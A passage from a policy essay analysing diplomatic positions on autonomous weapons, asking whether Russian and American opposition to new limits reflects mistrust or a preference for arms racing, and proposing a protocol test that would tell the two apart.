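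Austria replied that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Existing law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it doesn't settle how much of that work a person must do. One army might have an officer examine every target for ten minutes, while another releases 100 drones to hunt targets for an hour, and both could claim to comply. Russia is right that existing law applies to these weapons, but letting each state choose its form of control would allow almost any amount of autonomy.

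Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, according to Martyshchenko, even though its drones increasingly rely on AI guidance. This is possibly because the experts' definition seems to exclude a drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot has marked. Under that definition, Ukraine might keep its most useful form of autonomy while Russia gave up drones that choose their own targets.

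### Mistrust or a preference for racing

For ordinary weapons, Russia and the United States seem to prefer the freedom to race. If the major powers wanted restraint but lacked trust, they would probably offer to accept limits on condition that their rivals did too, and ask for ways to verify compliance. The record on autonomous weapons mostly doesn't fit this. Russia denies that new limits are needed, and the American objection to fixed thresholds would remain even if every rival complied. Both governments also opposed steps that left them almost no risk of being cheated.

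Nuclear weapons differ from other weapons because each government has strong reasons of its own to keep a person in charge of their use, whatever its rival does. Leaders can therefore promise this without inspections. Restraint is the better choice even for a state that expects its rival to cheat, so in game theory terms the situation resembles neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

China's position is less clear. It told the September meeting that it supports the continuous development of rules for new technologies. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control but leaves ample room for interpretation. China can also sound supportive at little risk while Russia and the United States block new rules.

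Mistrust may still explain part of the American and Russian position. A government that is certain its rival would cheat has little reason to make a conditional offer, so it can appear to prefer racing. A proposed protocol that took effect only after the United States, Russia and China had all joined, with some means of checking compliance, would better distinguish mistrust from a preference for racing. A state that wanted restraint but feared being the only one to comply could accept those terms, while a state that preferred to race would still refuse.
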